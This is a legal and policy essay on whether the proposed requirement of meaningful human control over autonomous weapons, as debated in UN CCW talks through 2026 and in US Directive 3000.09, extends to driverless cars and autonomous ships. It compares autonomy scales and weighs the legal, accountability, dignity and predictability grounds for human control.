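# Does the Requirement of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Apply to Autonomous Cars and Ships?

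## What it would mean for the requirement to carry over

Meaningful human control is a proposed legal requirement for weapons. If a weapon can select and attack targets by itself, people would have to keep enough real influence over it for its acts to count as theirs. States, lawyers and campaigners have argued over the proposal since 2013. In November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva extended the talks by two years without committing anyone to binding rules (Jamaica Gleaner, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Over the same period, engineers have removed the driver from some cars and begun to remove the crew from some ships. The question is whether the requirement, or the reasoning behind it, applies to those machines too.

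Some armed drones, taxis and cargo ships can now do without a person something that used to need one. Once someone activates the drone, it searches an area and strikes whatever matches a stored description. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who launched it may not know which target it will hit, or when or where. Commercial taxi services already carry passengers across cities with nobody at the wheel. Cargo ships also approach harbours with nobody on the bridge, though so far mostly in trials. All three can kill, but only the drone is designed to. How much that difference matters depends on what the requirement is for and on what it means for a legal requirement to "carry over", a phrase lawyers can use in at least four ways.

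The content of the requirement is disputed. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, defines it broadly as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees what the system does and can intervene. American officials have objected that control is the wrong thing to ask for. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US delegation's example of an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but presses the approval button by reflex, and so exercises hardly any judgement. Since 2024 governments have mostly written "human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control". The vagueness of the older phrase was part of its appeal. According to *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, it let states with different positions talk to one another and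 avoid arguing over where automation ends and autonomy begins. The same vagueness makes it harder to tell whether a taxi company meets the standard.

### Who is in the loop, and which loop

Most of the weapons debate describes human control in terms of a loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, set out the usual definitions. A weapon with a human *in the loop* selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human *on the loop* does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A weapon with the human *out of the loop* acts without any human input. The report also counts a weapon as out of the loop, whatever its makers call it, if supervision is so limited that the operator could not really stop it.

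Terms such as "in the loop" are less precise than they sound, because they don't specify which loop. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI ethics, gives the example of a pilot who finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and fires an air-to-air missile, which then switches on its own radar and guides itself to the target. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch but not for the guidance. A taxi passenger is in much the same position, choosing the destination but not the lane changes.

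Road engineers use a finer scale, with six levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). It comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that most of the industry uses. The boundary that matters here is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time, even without warning. From Level 3 up, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, an automated driving system performs the entire driving task while it is engaged.

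The upper levels differ in what the human must do when something goes wrong. In an older wording of the standard, reproduced in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, a Level 3 system relies on the human to respond to a request to intervene. A Level 4 system can handle the situation even if the human does not respond. A Level 5 system can do this on any road and in any conditions that a human driver could manage. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* stresses that the levels apply to features, not whole vehicles. Each feature has an operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work. One feature might handle motorway traffic jams, another a single neighbourhood in good weather. A driverless taxi is a Level 4 case because it needs nobody ready to take the wheel, but only within its domain.

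For ships the usual scale comes from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping. The IMO's *Autonomous shipping* lists four degrees of autonomy, which the agency drew up for a review of its treaties that it carried out in 2021:

| Degree | Who controls the ship | Who is on board |
|---|---|---|
| One | Seafarers, with some automated processes | Seafarers, ready to take control |
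| Two | People at another location | Seafarers, who can take control |
| Three | People at another location | No seafarers |
| Four | The ship's own operating system | Not specified |

In this table, the step from Degree two to Degree three only removes people from the ship, while the step to Degree four changes who decides. *From technology to law*, a study of sea drones, uses "unmanned" to mean that no one is on board and "autonomous" for the question of whether a human or a machine makes the decisions. A Degree three ship has an empty bridge but still has a human in the loop ashore, and a Level 4 taxi often carries several people, none of whom is driving. Whether a seat or bridge is empty is therefore poor evidence of whether a human is in control.

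The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026) no longer relies on the four degrees. It uses "modes of operation", which describe whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated and whether anyone is on board. The mode can change between phases of a voyage, so a ship might cross open water on its own and come into port under remote control. Whether it is under human control couldn't then be answered for the ship as a whole, only for a given function at a given phase of the voyage.

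### Moving and choosing whom to harm

The weapons debate depends on a distinction that none of these scales captures. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, counts a weapon as autonomous only if, once activated, it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes the trigger as a match between sensor readings and a generalized "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. Land mines fit this description, although they do not move and contain no AI. A drone that flies itself to the battlefield but leaves the strike to an operator does not, because autonomous navigation alone does not make a weapon autonomous in the ICRC's sense.

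Firlej and Taeihagh divide a weapon's functions into trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility, any of which can be autonomous while the others are not. Precision-guided munitions move and trigger by themselves, and some also navigate, but people choose the target. In a Samsung sentry gun, only the targeting is autonomous, using motion detectors.

A driverless taxi or an autonomous freighter has navigation and mobility but nothing that corresponds to the other two. Its software classifies the people and objects around it, as a weapon's does, but it does so to avoid hitting them. A weapon that kills somebody who matches its target profile has worked as intended, whereas something has failed when a taxi kills a pedestrian. The objection that it is wrong to let a machine decide that a particular person shall die therefore has little application to ordinary traffic.

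There are two replies to this. One is that a car may face an unavoidable crash and have to "choose" between victims, the trolley problem familiar from newspaper articles. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, dismisses this reply on the grounds that such cases seem to offer nothing new to ethical theory or to the people who program the cars. The more serious reply is that the absence of a target matters little to the person who is run over. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* argues that the need for direct human control grows with the complexity of the task and its surroundings, especially where there is a risk of death, injury or damage to property. That argument does not depend on the presence of a weapon, so it also applies to a car at a busy junction.

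But if risk is the reason for requiring human control, it matters whether human control lowers the risk, and on the roads this is far from obvious. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* puts deaths from human driving at roughly a million a year, a number autonomous vehicles are meant to reduce. A rule that kept a person in charge for the sake of safety would defeat its purpose wherever the machine drove better. The objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill would still hold even if the machine were proven to make fewer mistakes. Both reasons support human control of weapons, but they can lead to different conclusions about cars.

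### Four ways for a requirement to transfer

Scholars already use the concept outside the military. Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, for instance, examine whether it can make autonomous systems at sea ethical and safe. That shows that the idea travels, which is a different matter from a legal duty travelling. A duty could do so in any of the following ways:

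- **Direct coverage.** The rule on weapons reaches the new machine by its own terms. Example: a driverless lorry with a gun that picks and fires on its own targets is an autonomous weapon system, whatever else it may be.
- **Analogy.** The rule does not reach the new machine, but the reason for the rule does. Example: if the rule exists so that somebody can fairly answer for a death, a death caused by a driverless taxi calls for the same thing.
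- **Existing equivalent.** The law of the road or the sea already demands human control on its own account. Example: a treaty clause that puts every ship in the charge of a master, if "master" has to mean a person.
- **Borrowing.** Legislators find the idea attractive and enact it. Example: a parliament copies the phrase "meaningful human control" into its road traffic act.

To show that the requirement directly covers autonomous cars and ships, one must prove that a binding rule exists and that its scope extends to them. No treaty yet sets out such a rule specifically for autonomous weapons. Mandrioli's *Autonomous Navigation and International Law*, the study that addresses this question most directly for ships, reports that lawyers who think the rule is binding disagree about its source. Some see a new rule of customary law emerging, which would require consistent practice by states and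 a belief among them that the law obliges them to act this way. Others rely on the Martens Clause, a provision in many treaties on armed conflict that protects people through "the principles of humanity" where no specific rule exists.

The nearest texts are worded narrowly. In 2015 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called for meaningful human control over machine autonomy in "the selection of human targets or the use of force". A UN expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument in September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes that narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law. Someone who claims that the same rule governs autonomous taxis would have to explain how a collision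 is a "use of force" or find a broader text.

Extending the requirement by analogy takes less textual support but more argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes analogy as following an earlier decision in a later case because the two are similar, whereas precedent applies where they are the same. The result therefore depends on which similarities count. The encyclopedia's example, which it uses for precedent, is a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable. The bottle could be described as a drink, an article for human use, or something capable of causing injury if negligently made, and each description yields a rule of different scope. An autonomous weapon can likewise be described as a machine that decides to kill, a machine that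 applies force, or a machine that may cause death with no human decision close to the event. Only the last description plainly covers a car.

For the analogy to succeed, an advocate must identify the reason for the weapons rule, show that this reason also holds on the road or at sea, and deal with any difference that would justify another result. Bordin (2018), in *Analogy in International Legal Reasoning*, connects the authority of arguments by analogy with the demand that the law treat like cases alike. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists deny that analogy in law is a form of reasoning at all.

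If the law on cars or ships already contains an equivalent requirement, proving it does not depend on the weapons debate. The question is whether a rule already in force *requires* a human being to have real influence, or whether its drafters merely assumed there would be one because they knew of no alternative. For example, the collision regulations for ships demand a proper lookout "by sight and hearing", and whether a camera and a microphone could comply is a matter of interpretation. Mandrioli quotes a warning from the weapons literature against concluding that human control is a legal requirement just because older technology could not do without it, since this assumes what needs to be proved. Mandrioli compares the issue to city streets, where a new kind of vehicle may conflict with several traffic rules without being unlawful in itself. An advocate would have to show that the rule's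 purpose cannot be met without a person, even where a machine performs the task equally well.

Borrowing seems the simplest of the four to establish, because it requires only a lawmaker with the power to act and a text, not any likeness between weapons and taxis. Such texts vary in how binding they are. The IMO's new code, for example, includes human oversight and control among its objectives but is non-mandatory for now. A maritime rule that resembles the weapons proposal also may not derive from it, since ships had masters long before anyone worried about autonomous weapons. Only the drafting history could show whether it does. Influence can also run from civilian machines to weapons. When the ICRC (2019) argued for human control over weapons, it pointed to the strict standards on supervision, intervention and deactivation that industry had already set for civilian machines, including self-driving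 cars.

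## The requirement in the weapons debate and the reasons given for it

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law and is named after the treaty article obliging states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In 2013 British ministers were promising that weapons would always operate under human control. Article 36 objected in its paper *Killer Robots*, published that April, that the promise meant little until the government explained what sort of control it had in mind. It asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The words "individual attacks" matter as much as "meaningful", because a general who orders a campaign and an engineer who writes targeting software both have some control over everything that follows without controlling each attack.

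In November 2013, Article 36 set out three conditions for meaningful human control in *Structuring Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The people who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reason a particular object has been identified as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive act. Those who assess the information and execute the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes reduced the idea to two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). The first is that a machine that applies force with no human control at all is unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not control the machine. The premises leave open the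 many cases between these two.

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof saw some use in that openness, arguing that a loose standard is easier for states to accept and can adapt as technology changes. The danger is that a government might rely on a loose reading to excuse a weapon that the older rules protecting civilians would prohibit. Crootof therefore proposed that existing humanitarian law set a minimum that any reading of the new phrase must meet. This works for weapons, but the law of armed conflict does not govern ordinary traffic, so for cars and merchant ships the phrase has no minimum content until some other body of law supplies one.

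### What states have agreed so far

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. Informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 led to a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met yearly since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. None of the protocols deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (1 December 2025) affirms that the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law apply to them.

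The nearest thing to an agreed standard is the set of "elements of an instrument" that the expert group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements a week later at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements characterise lethal autonomous weapon systems, affirm that humanitarian law applies to these weapons, and require control and human judgement so that their use complies with the law applicable in armed conflict. They also require that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, and include measures to reduce risk and measures on responsibility and accountability.

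The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes an integrated combination of one or more weapons with technological components, able to identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A civilian machine with no weapon in it falls outside this description, however capable its sensors and software are. Shortly before adoption, the chair stated in a United Nations transcript that a system's capability matters, rather than the purpose for which it was designed or its primary function. The chair also explained how much human selection takes a weapon out of the category. It may be enough for the people planning the attack to pick out one particular enemy formation. If they name only a class of targets and the weapon selects which members to strike, the weapon is still autonomous.

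On control itself, the adopted text is thinner than the drafts. Paragraph 36 of the July draft listed measures that would give the idea practical content, and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group, picked out four of them:

- A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon, so that a human can assess compliance with legal obligations and ethical considerations.
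- Operators restrict the scale, duration and area of its use, the types of target and the number of engagements.
- Only a human can change the target or the mission parameters.
- Someone can deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had asked states to keep this level of detail, but the final version left some of it out. At the United Nations preparatory meeting, France listed limits on a system changing its own mission parameters among the missing elements, and Panama regretted the absence of operational guidance on applying judgement and control. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch reported that the final version also dropped references to ethical considerations,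 design and development, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

Delegates negotiated even the order of the words. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Delegates eventually settled on "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer directly precedes "control". Greece preferred the earlier wording but said, according to a United Nations transcript, that it could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Italy's delegate added that humans may exercise it directly or indirectly. Indirect control could plausibly include setting limits in advance and then leaving the weapon to work within them, which is much less than Article 36 had asked for in 2013.

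Before the text was adopted, Türkiye's delegate stated for the United Nations record that its references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not call for constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye understood the word "must" in the text to restate whatever obligations each state already had. It also denied that joining the consensus amounted to accepting the formulations as customary law. One state's reservations cannot stop a custom from forming, but they make it hard to cite the consensus as proof that states believe themselves bound.

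The Review Conference of November 2026 did not agree to negotiate a binding instrument. About 70 of the convention's 128 parties supported doing so, by Human Rights Watch's count, but the convention works by consensus. Russia, Israel and the United States opposed binding rules, and the United States proposed working on non-binding guidelines for five years, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference agreed on "develop", Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. During a two-year extension, the expert group is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, which could still be a binding protocol, Anews reported. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had called for negotiations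 in a General Assembly committee the month before.

So the weapons requirement is unfinished, and anyone who wants to extend it to cars or ships has to argue from the reasons behind it. Four reasons recur in the debate. States and campaigners usually present them together, but they rest on different premises, so an objection to one may not apply to another.

### Judgements that the law of war asks of people

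Humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians and attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. It also requires feasible precautions. The argument for human control starts from the fact that these rules bind the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. Complying with the rules takes judgement about particular circumstances, since no formula converts civilian deaths into units of military advantage. According to the argument, the user of an autonomous weapon knows too little about the particular strike to judge it, so people must keep enough control over the circumstances to be able to judge. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021), a statement to the expert group, makes roughly this argument when it warns that such weapons challenge people's ability to comply with the rules.

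The ICRC gives examples of how quickly circumstances can change. A soldier may surrender or be wounded after someone activates the weapon but before it fires, and attacking that soldier is then illegal. Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's weapons unit, pointed out in an interview reproduced in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* that a munition circling in search of enemy radar may dive onto a radar mounted on infrastructure that civilians also use. The ICRC's working paper describes a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to carrying civilians before the strike.

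There are two arguments for the requirement. The first is that present machines cannot assess a situation well enough, which would no longer apply if the technology improved sufficiently. The second is that the law places duties on people. This would still apply to a machine with perfect perception, because the machine would have no legal duties to fulfil.

Russia and the United States reply that existing law is sufficient. Russia told the September United Nations meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. It accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods. According to the Lieber Institute, the United States argues that the law already requires human judgement in distinguishing targets, weighing harm and taking precautions, and that a fixed threshold would ignore the differences between weapons. A system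 defending against drones under heavy attack may need less human input in real time than a munition circling over a city. Since 2012, American policy in Directive 3000.09 has therefore required "appropriate levels of human judgment" without setting a fixed amount. The American delegation also argued that fixed standards would put a military at a disadvantage if its adversaries followed none.

This is a serious argument against a new treaty, but it does little to weaken the underlying reason for the requirement. Both governments accept that people must somehow ensure that the law is obeyed, but they disagree about who decides how.

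A more awkward objection is that the rules do not fix how soon before the explosion a commander has to make the judgement. Gunners fire at places they cannot see, using information that is already some minutes old. If a commander knows the area, the period and the kind of object that will trigger the weapon, the premise that they know too little may be false. Gisel's own example of warship missile defences supports this. The crew supervises the system without approving each shot, and Gisel considered the risks relatively limited on the high seas, against missiles with identifiable signatures. The premise gets closer to the truth as the area grows, the mission lengthens and the targets become harder to tell from civilian objects. The argument from the law of war therefore supports limits on how people use a weapon more clearly than it supports human approval of every strike.

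Requiring a human to approve every strike may not achieve much. A Lieber Institute paper describes Lavender, an Israeli system that generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza after October 2023. Operators often spent about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a strike. The paper uses the case to question whether the flexible American standard would survive a long war, but a treaty that only required a human to approve each target would have the same weakness.

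### Someone to answer for the death

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), which the campaign coalition delivered to the expert group in March, says that meaningful accountability is possible only if there is meaningful human control. The argument needs three premises: someone should answer for an unlawful killing; a machine cannot, since punishment and blame mean nothing to it; and it is fair to hold a person responsible only for what they could foresee and influence. If nobody could foresee or influence the particular attack, there is a responsibility gap.

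States disagree about whether the gap exists. In den Bosch told Reuters that some want new rules because humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. The United States replies that responsibility always stays with the people who design the weapon, approve it, set its mission or monitor it. The drafts of the elements also stated that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. But even if a commander remains responsible, a court may not be able to convict them. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, or on some views recklessness, and a commander who launches a tested weapon in good faith may have none of these when it hits a school bus.

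The strongest objection rejects the premise about fairness. The law often holds people responsible for what they did not control. States are responsible for the acts of their armed forces, employers for their employees' negligence and manufacturers for defective products, in many legal systems without proof of fault. If the aim is to compensate victims and give somebody a reason to take care, a legislator can name the responsible party in advance without putting a person in the loop.

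This answer works well for compensation but badly for blame. Imprisoning an officer for a malfunction that the officer could not have foreseen would close the gap, but it would be unjust. So the strength of accountability as a reason for human control depends on what "accountability" has to include. Criminal guilt requires that a person had some real influence over the act, while payment, investigation and correction require only an identifiable party who can pay. Even human control does not guarantee that anyone will answer for a death, since soldiers can make honest mistakes that kill civilians without committing any crime.

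### Dignity and the Martens Clause

Gisel, of the ICRC, told AFP that weapons aimed at people reduce human beings to data captured by sensors and analysed by algorithms, so that a machine process determines who lives and who dies. This becomes an argument for human control only if one accepts three further premises. The first is that a person who is killed is owed a decision by someone capable of grasping the value of a life. The second is that a machine matching sensor readings to a profile cannot make such a decision, and the third is that the human who activated it earlier did not make that decision on its behalf.

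The argument applies only to weapons that target people. The ICRC therefore asked states to ban all autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or proximity, or whose target profile represents people, and to restrict those used against other targets. States left out the ban.

The legal argument for this reason relies on the Martens Clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. When delegates could not agree on the status of civilians who took up arms against an occupying army, Martens proposed a preamble stating that, in cases the treaty did not cover, people remained under principles drawn from custom, humanity and the requirements of the public conscience. Read narrowly, the clause means that a weapon is not automatically permitted because no specific rule bans it. A broader reading holds that humanity and public conscience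 can forbid a weapon by themselves, so a practice that most people find abhorrent could be unlawful even without a treaty banning it.

The dignity argument needs something close to the ambitious reading of the Martens clause, and that reading is contested. In the nuclear weapons case before the International Court of Justice in the 1990s, Russia argued that modern treaties had made the clause redundant. Public conscience is also hard to measure. The call by 163 states for negotiations is evidence of widespread unease, but voting to negotiate a rule is hard to reconcile with the claim that the rule already exists, although states sometimes write down rules they think already bind them.

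The requirement also faces a moral difficulty, which is probably the harder one. War has long killed people whom nobody considered individually, such as soldiers shelled in a trench, and it isn't obvious that they would be any worse off if an algorithm had chosen the moment. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaced, insisting on a human decision would mean accepting more deaths so that those killed could die with more dignity. A defender can answer that the artillery officer at least decided on this attack on these people, and lives with that decision afterwards. That is a real difference, but people who share all the facts can disagree about how many lives it is worth.

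### Effects that people can foresee and limit

In a 2021 statement, the ICRC said "the central challenge" with autonomous weapons is the difficulty of anticipating and limiting their effects. Humanitarian law prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Something in its surroundings triggers an autonomous weapon, so its effects depend on what is there when it arrives. If its software learned from data, users may also be unable to tell how it will classify something new. People should therefore use such a weapon only where they can foresee and limit what it will do. That year, the ICRC found that armed forces were mostly keeping to such conditions. They used the weapons against certain military objects, for short periods, in areas without civilians and under close supervision. The ICRC worried that each of these limits was loosening.

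The July draft had addressed this directly. According to the ICRC, one paragraph prohibited the use of weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires, and another called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the chair's acknowledgement on 3 September that some delegations did not regard these as agreed terms of humanitarian law. The final version omits the four terms, but the requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects remains.

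This is a good argument for caution, but it may not be an argument for *human control*. An engineer can make a weapon's effects more predictable by testing it, restricting where it operates and having it shut down when a sensor fails, and none of this needs a person watching. A tired or frightened operator may well be the least predictable part of the system. Choosing the limits and keeping the power to deactivate the weapon could themselves count as forms of control, which is how the draft treated them. But then control includes decisions that people make long before the event, and a requirement of control in that sense can be met even if nobody is involved when the machine acts.

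### How much control, and over which weapon

If the grounds call for different things, one fixed level of control is unlikely to satisfy all of them. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini drew that conclusion in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), which builds on a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The levels run from most to least human control:

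1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects the target and a person must approve before the attack.
4. Software selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto.
5. Software selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini assign three roles to the human. The person acts as a "fail-safe actor", who helps to stop a malfunction from turning into an indiscriminate attack; an "accountability attractor", who meets the conditions for criminal responsibility; and a "moral agency enactor", who ensures that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. The level of human control needed for these roles depends on the weapon and the context. Because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave, the more stringent levels apply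 by default, and states may allow exceptions only by international agreement. A ship's defence against incoming missiles is an obvious candidate for letting a human veto an action instead of requiring prior approval, since the crew could die while waiting for a considered decision.

The model addresses the American objection to a single standard for all weapons without leaving each government to decide what is appropriate. Its weakness is that the levels describe who does each task but not how well they do it. An operator who approves a target after twenty seconds is formally at the third level, but may contribute no more than one at the fourth who lets the time for a veto run out.

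For machines outside war, the default rule is the most interesting part because it rests on uncertainty, which can shrink. A taxi company can collect evidence from millions of ordinary journeys on the same streets where its cars will operate. An army cannot rehearse against the real enemy, who will also change tactics to deceive its sensors. Good evidence would weaken the case for a human fail-safe, but it would not provide a moral agent where one is needed, or someone who can be taken to court.

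### What each ground would need outside war

The law-of-war argument for human control depends on rules that have no role on roads or merchant ships, where nobody weighs civilian deaths against military advantage. To extend it to cars and ships, an advocate would have to find a rule of traffic or maritime law that requires comparable judgement and places that duty on a human being. Such a rule would be an existing equivalent rather than an analogy, and a legislature could change it, for example by transferring the duty to a company, unless a treaty prevented this.

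The argument from accountability extends more easily to civilian vehicles, since a bereaved family wants somebody to answer for the death whether a drone or a taxi caused it. But the families of people killed lawfully in war generally have no right to compensation, and if the killing was unlawful, often no court will hear their claim. A taxi operator usually has an insurer, can be sued and can lose its licence. To justify human control of the taxi on grounds of accountability, one must show that these arrangements leave out something important, most plausibly personal blame, and that putting a human in charge would supply it rather than merely provide somebody to punish.

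The dignity objection applies when a machine selects people for harm, in peace as well as in war. A police robot that chose whom to shoot would raise it. The ICRC warns that police might use anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and expects that this would usually violate human rights law. Ordinary collisions do not raise the objection, but it might apply if a manufacturer programmed cars to rank potential victims by age or social worth, because the software would then be choosing among people by profile.

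Of the reasons for requiring human control over weapons, predictability needs the least adjustment to apply to cars and ships. A heavy vehicle in a crowded street and a tanker in a narrow strait can both do serious harm if their behaviour surprises the people responsible for them, and the need to know the limits within which a machine is safe is not specific to the military. On the road or at sea, this reason supports requiring a tested system, a bounded operational design domain and some reliable way of stopping. It supports requiring a human at the wheel or on the bridge only where that person makes the outcome safer.

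## One government, two policies: American rules for weapons and for cars

The US Departments of Defense and Transportation treated the human operator in opposite ways in their policies on autonomous machines. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09*, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In 2018 the Department of Transportation announced in AV 3.0, its guidance on automated vehicles, that federal vehicle rules would "no longer assume" a human driver or even a human on board. Firlej and Taeihagh compared the two policies in 2020, using documents from 2012 to 2018, to find out what human control means once officials turn it into detailed rules.

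The two policies are not fully comparable. The directive is an order from the Pentagon to its own staff about weapons it buys and fires itself, while AV 3.0 was voluntary advice to companies and states about cars that the Department of Transportation would never operate. The directive also has to fit weapons into an existing chain of command, but nobody holds a position comparable to a commander's over a private car without a driver.

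### Direct control and control by design

Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct from indirect control. Direct control is a person's ability to decide or change what a machine does while it is operating. Indirect control, or control by design, is what people build in beforehand through engineering, testing and legal review. It depends on trust, since the user relies on the machine to behave predictably without needing to understand its inner workings. Each has subtypes:

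| Type of control | Who performs the task | Who can intervene | Weapons | Road vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: in the loop | Human | Human | An operator orders each attack | A licensed driver drives |
| Direct: on the loop | System | Human | An operator can override the weapon | A safety driver can take the wheel |
| Direct: remote | System or human | Human | A crew on the ground controls a drone | A remote operator can take over the car |
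| Indirect: design | System | System or human | Legal review, testing, training | Testing, data recorders, crash notification |
| Indirect: "ethical code" | System | System | No counterpart in the directive | Programmed rules for unavoidable crashes |

The bottom two rows fit oddly in a classification of *human* control, because no human has to do anything while the machine runs. Firlej and Taeihagh defend including the "ethical code" by arguing that people deliberately choose the moral rules a car will follow in a crash. Neither AV 3.0 nor the states had set any such rules.

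For weapons, the 2012 directive called for both indirect and direct control. Indirect control came before the military fielded a weapon. Military lawyers had to check whether a specific rule banned the weapon, whether it would by nature cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it was inherently indiscriminate. Engineers had to test its hardware and software, and the services had to write training and tactics for it. Direct control applied when something went wrong. If a weapon could not complete an attack within the time its commander intended, it had to break off or ask the operator for further input.

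Firlej and Taeihagh call this last resort a "finger on the button", and they found that the directive gave no guidance on when or how an operator should use it. In their example, a weapon starts attacking things beyond its original targets, and the operator has very little time to veto the attack. An operator who stops it may lose the fight, because the enemy's weapon does not pause for a human decision.

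Control by design also had a weakness, because nobody can test software against every input it might receive if it keeps learning while in use. In 2016 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged conventional testing inadequate for such software.

### What an urgent need can waive

The directive also let senior officials ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver in cases of "urgent military operational need", a phrase it did not define. On Firlej and Taeihagh's reading, the waiver could remove the testing requirements and the requirement that a person trigger the weapon, but not the legal review. They concluded that the legal review was the only design safeguard that effectively bound the military.

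The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Defense Department website, called the update "a clarification, not a major change", and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the sentence on appropriate levels of human judgment had not changed. Human Rights Watch (2023) saw the revision as a missed opportunity because it left the ambiguities of the 2012 text in place.

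The waiver in the new version, however, seems narrower than the old one as Firlej and Taeihagh describe it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment and that the weapon will break off or consult an operator if it cannot act as intended. The waiver can lift this review when the need is urgent. The policy on human judgment, the testing rules and a separate duty to conduct legal reviews are in other parts of the document, which the waiver does not mention.

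On paper, even an urgently needed weapon must meet the standard and skips only the high-level check. In practice that could matter a great deal, because the people who want the weapon quickly would decide whether it complies, when they have the least time to test it.

The directive also exempts some weapons from the senior review even when there is no emergency. One exempt group is systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire only at objects and an operator supervises them and can stop them. Here direct control partly makes up for lighter review at the design stage. Firlej and Taeihagh's two kinds of control can therefore substitute for each other to some extent, and a government can shift human involvement between design and use and still call a weapon controlled.

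### The Pentagon's policy in 2026

The 2023 directive may have been updated since. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, a news report from later in September, still described the January 2023 directive as the policy, which is weak evidence that no replacement had appeared.

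The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A person could meet this standard by watching what a weapon does and correcting it after a bad strike. This standard is weaker than one requiring human judgment over the use of force, although the memorandum also requires AI systems to respect the chain of command.

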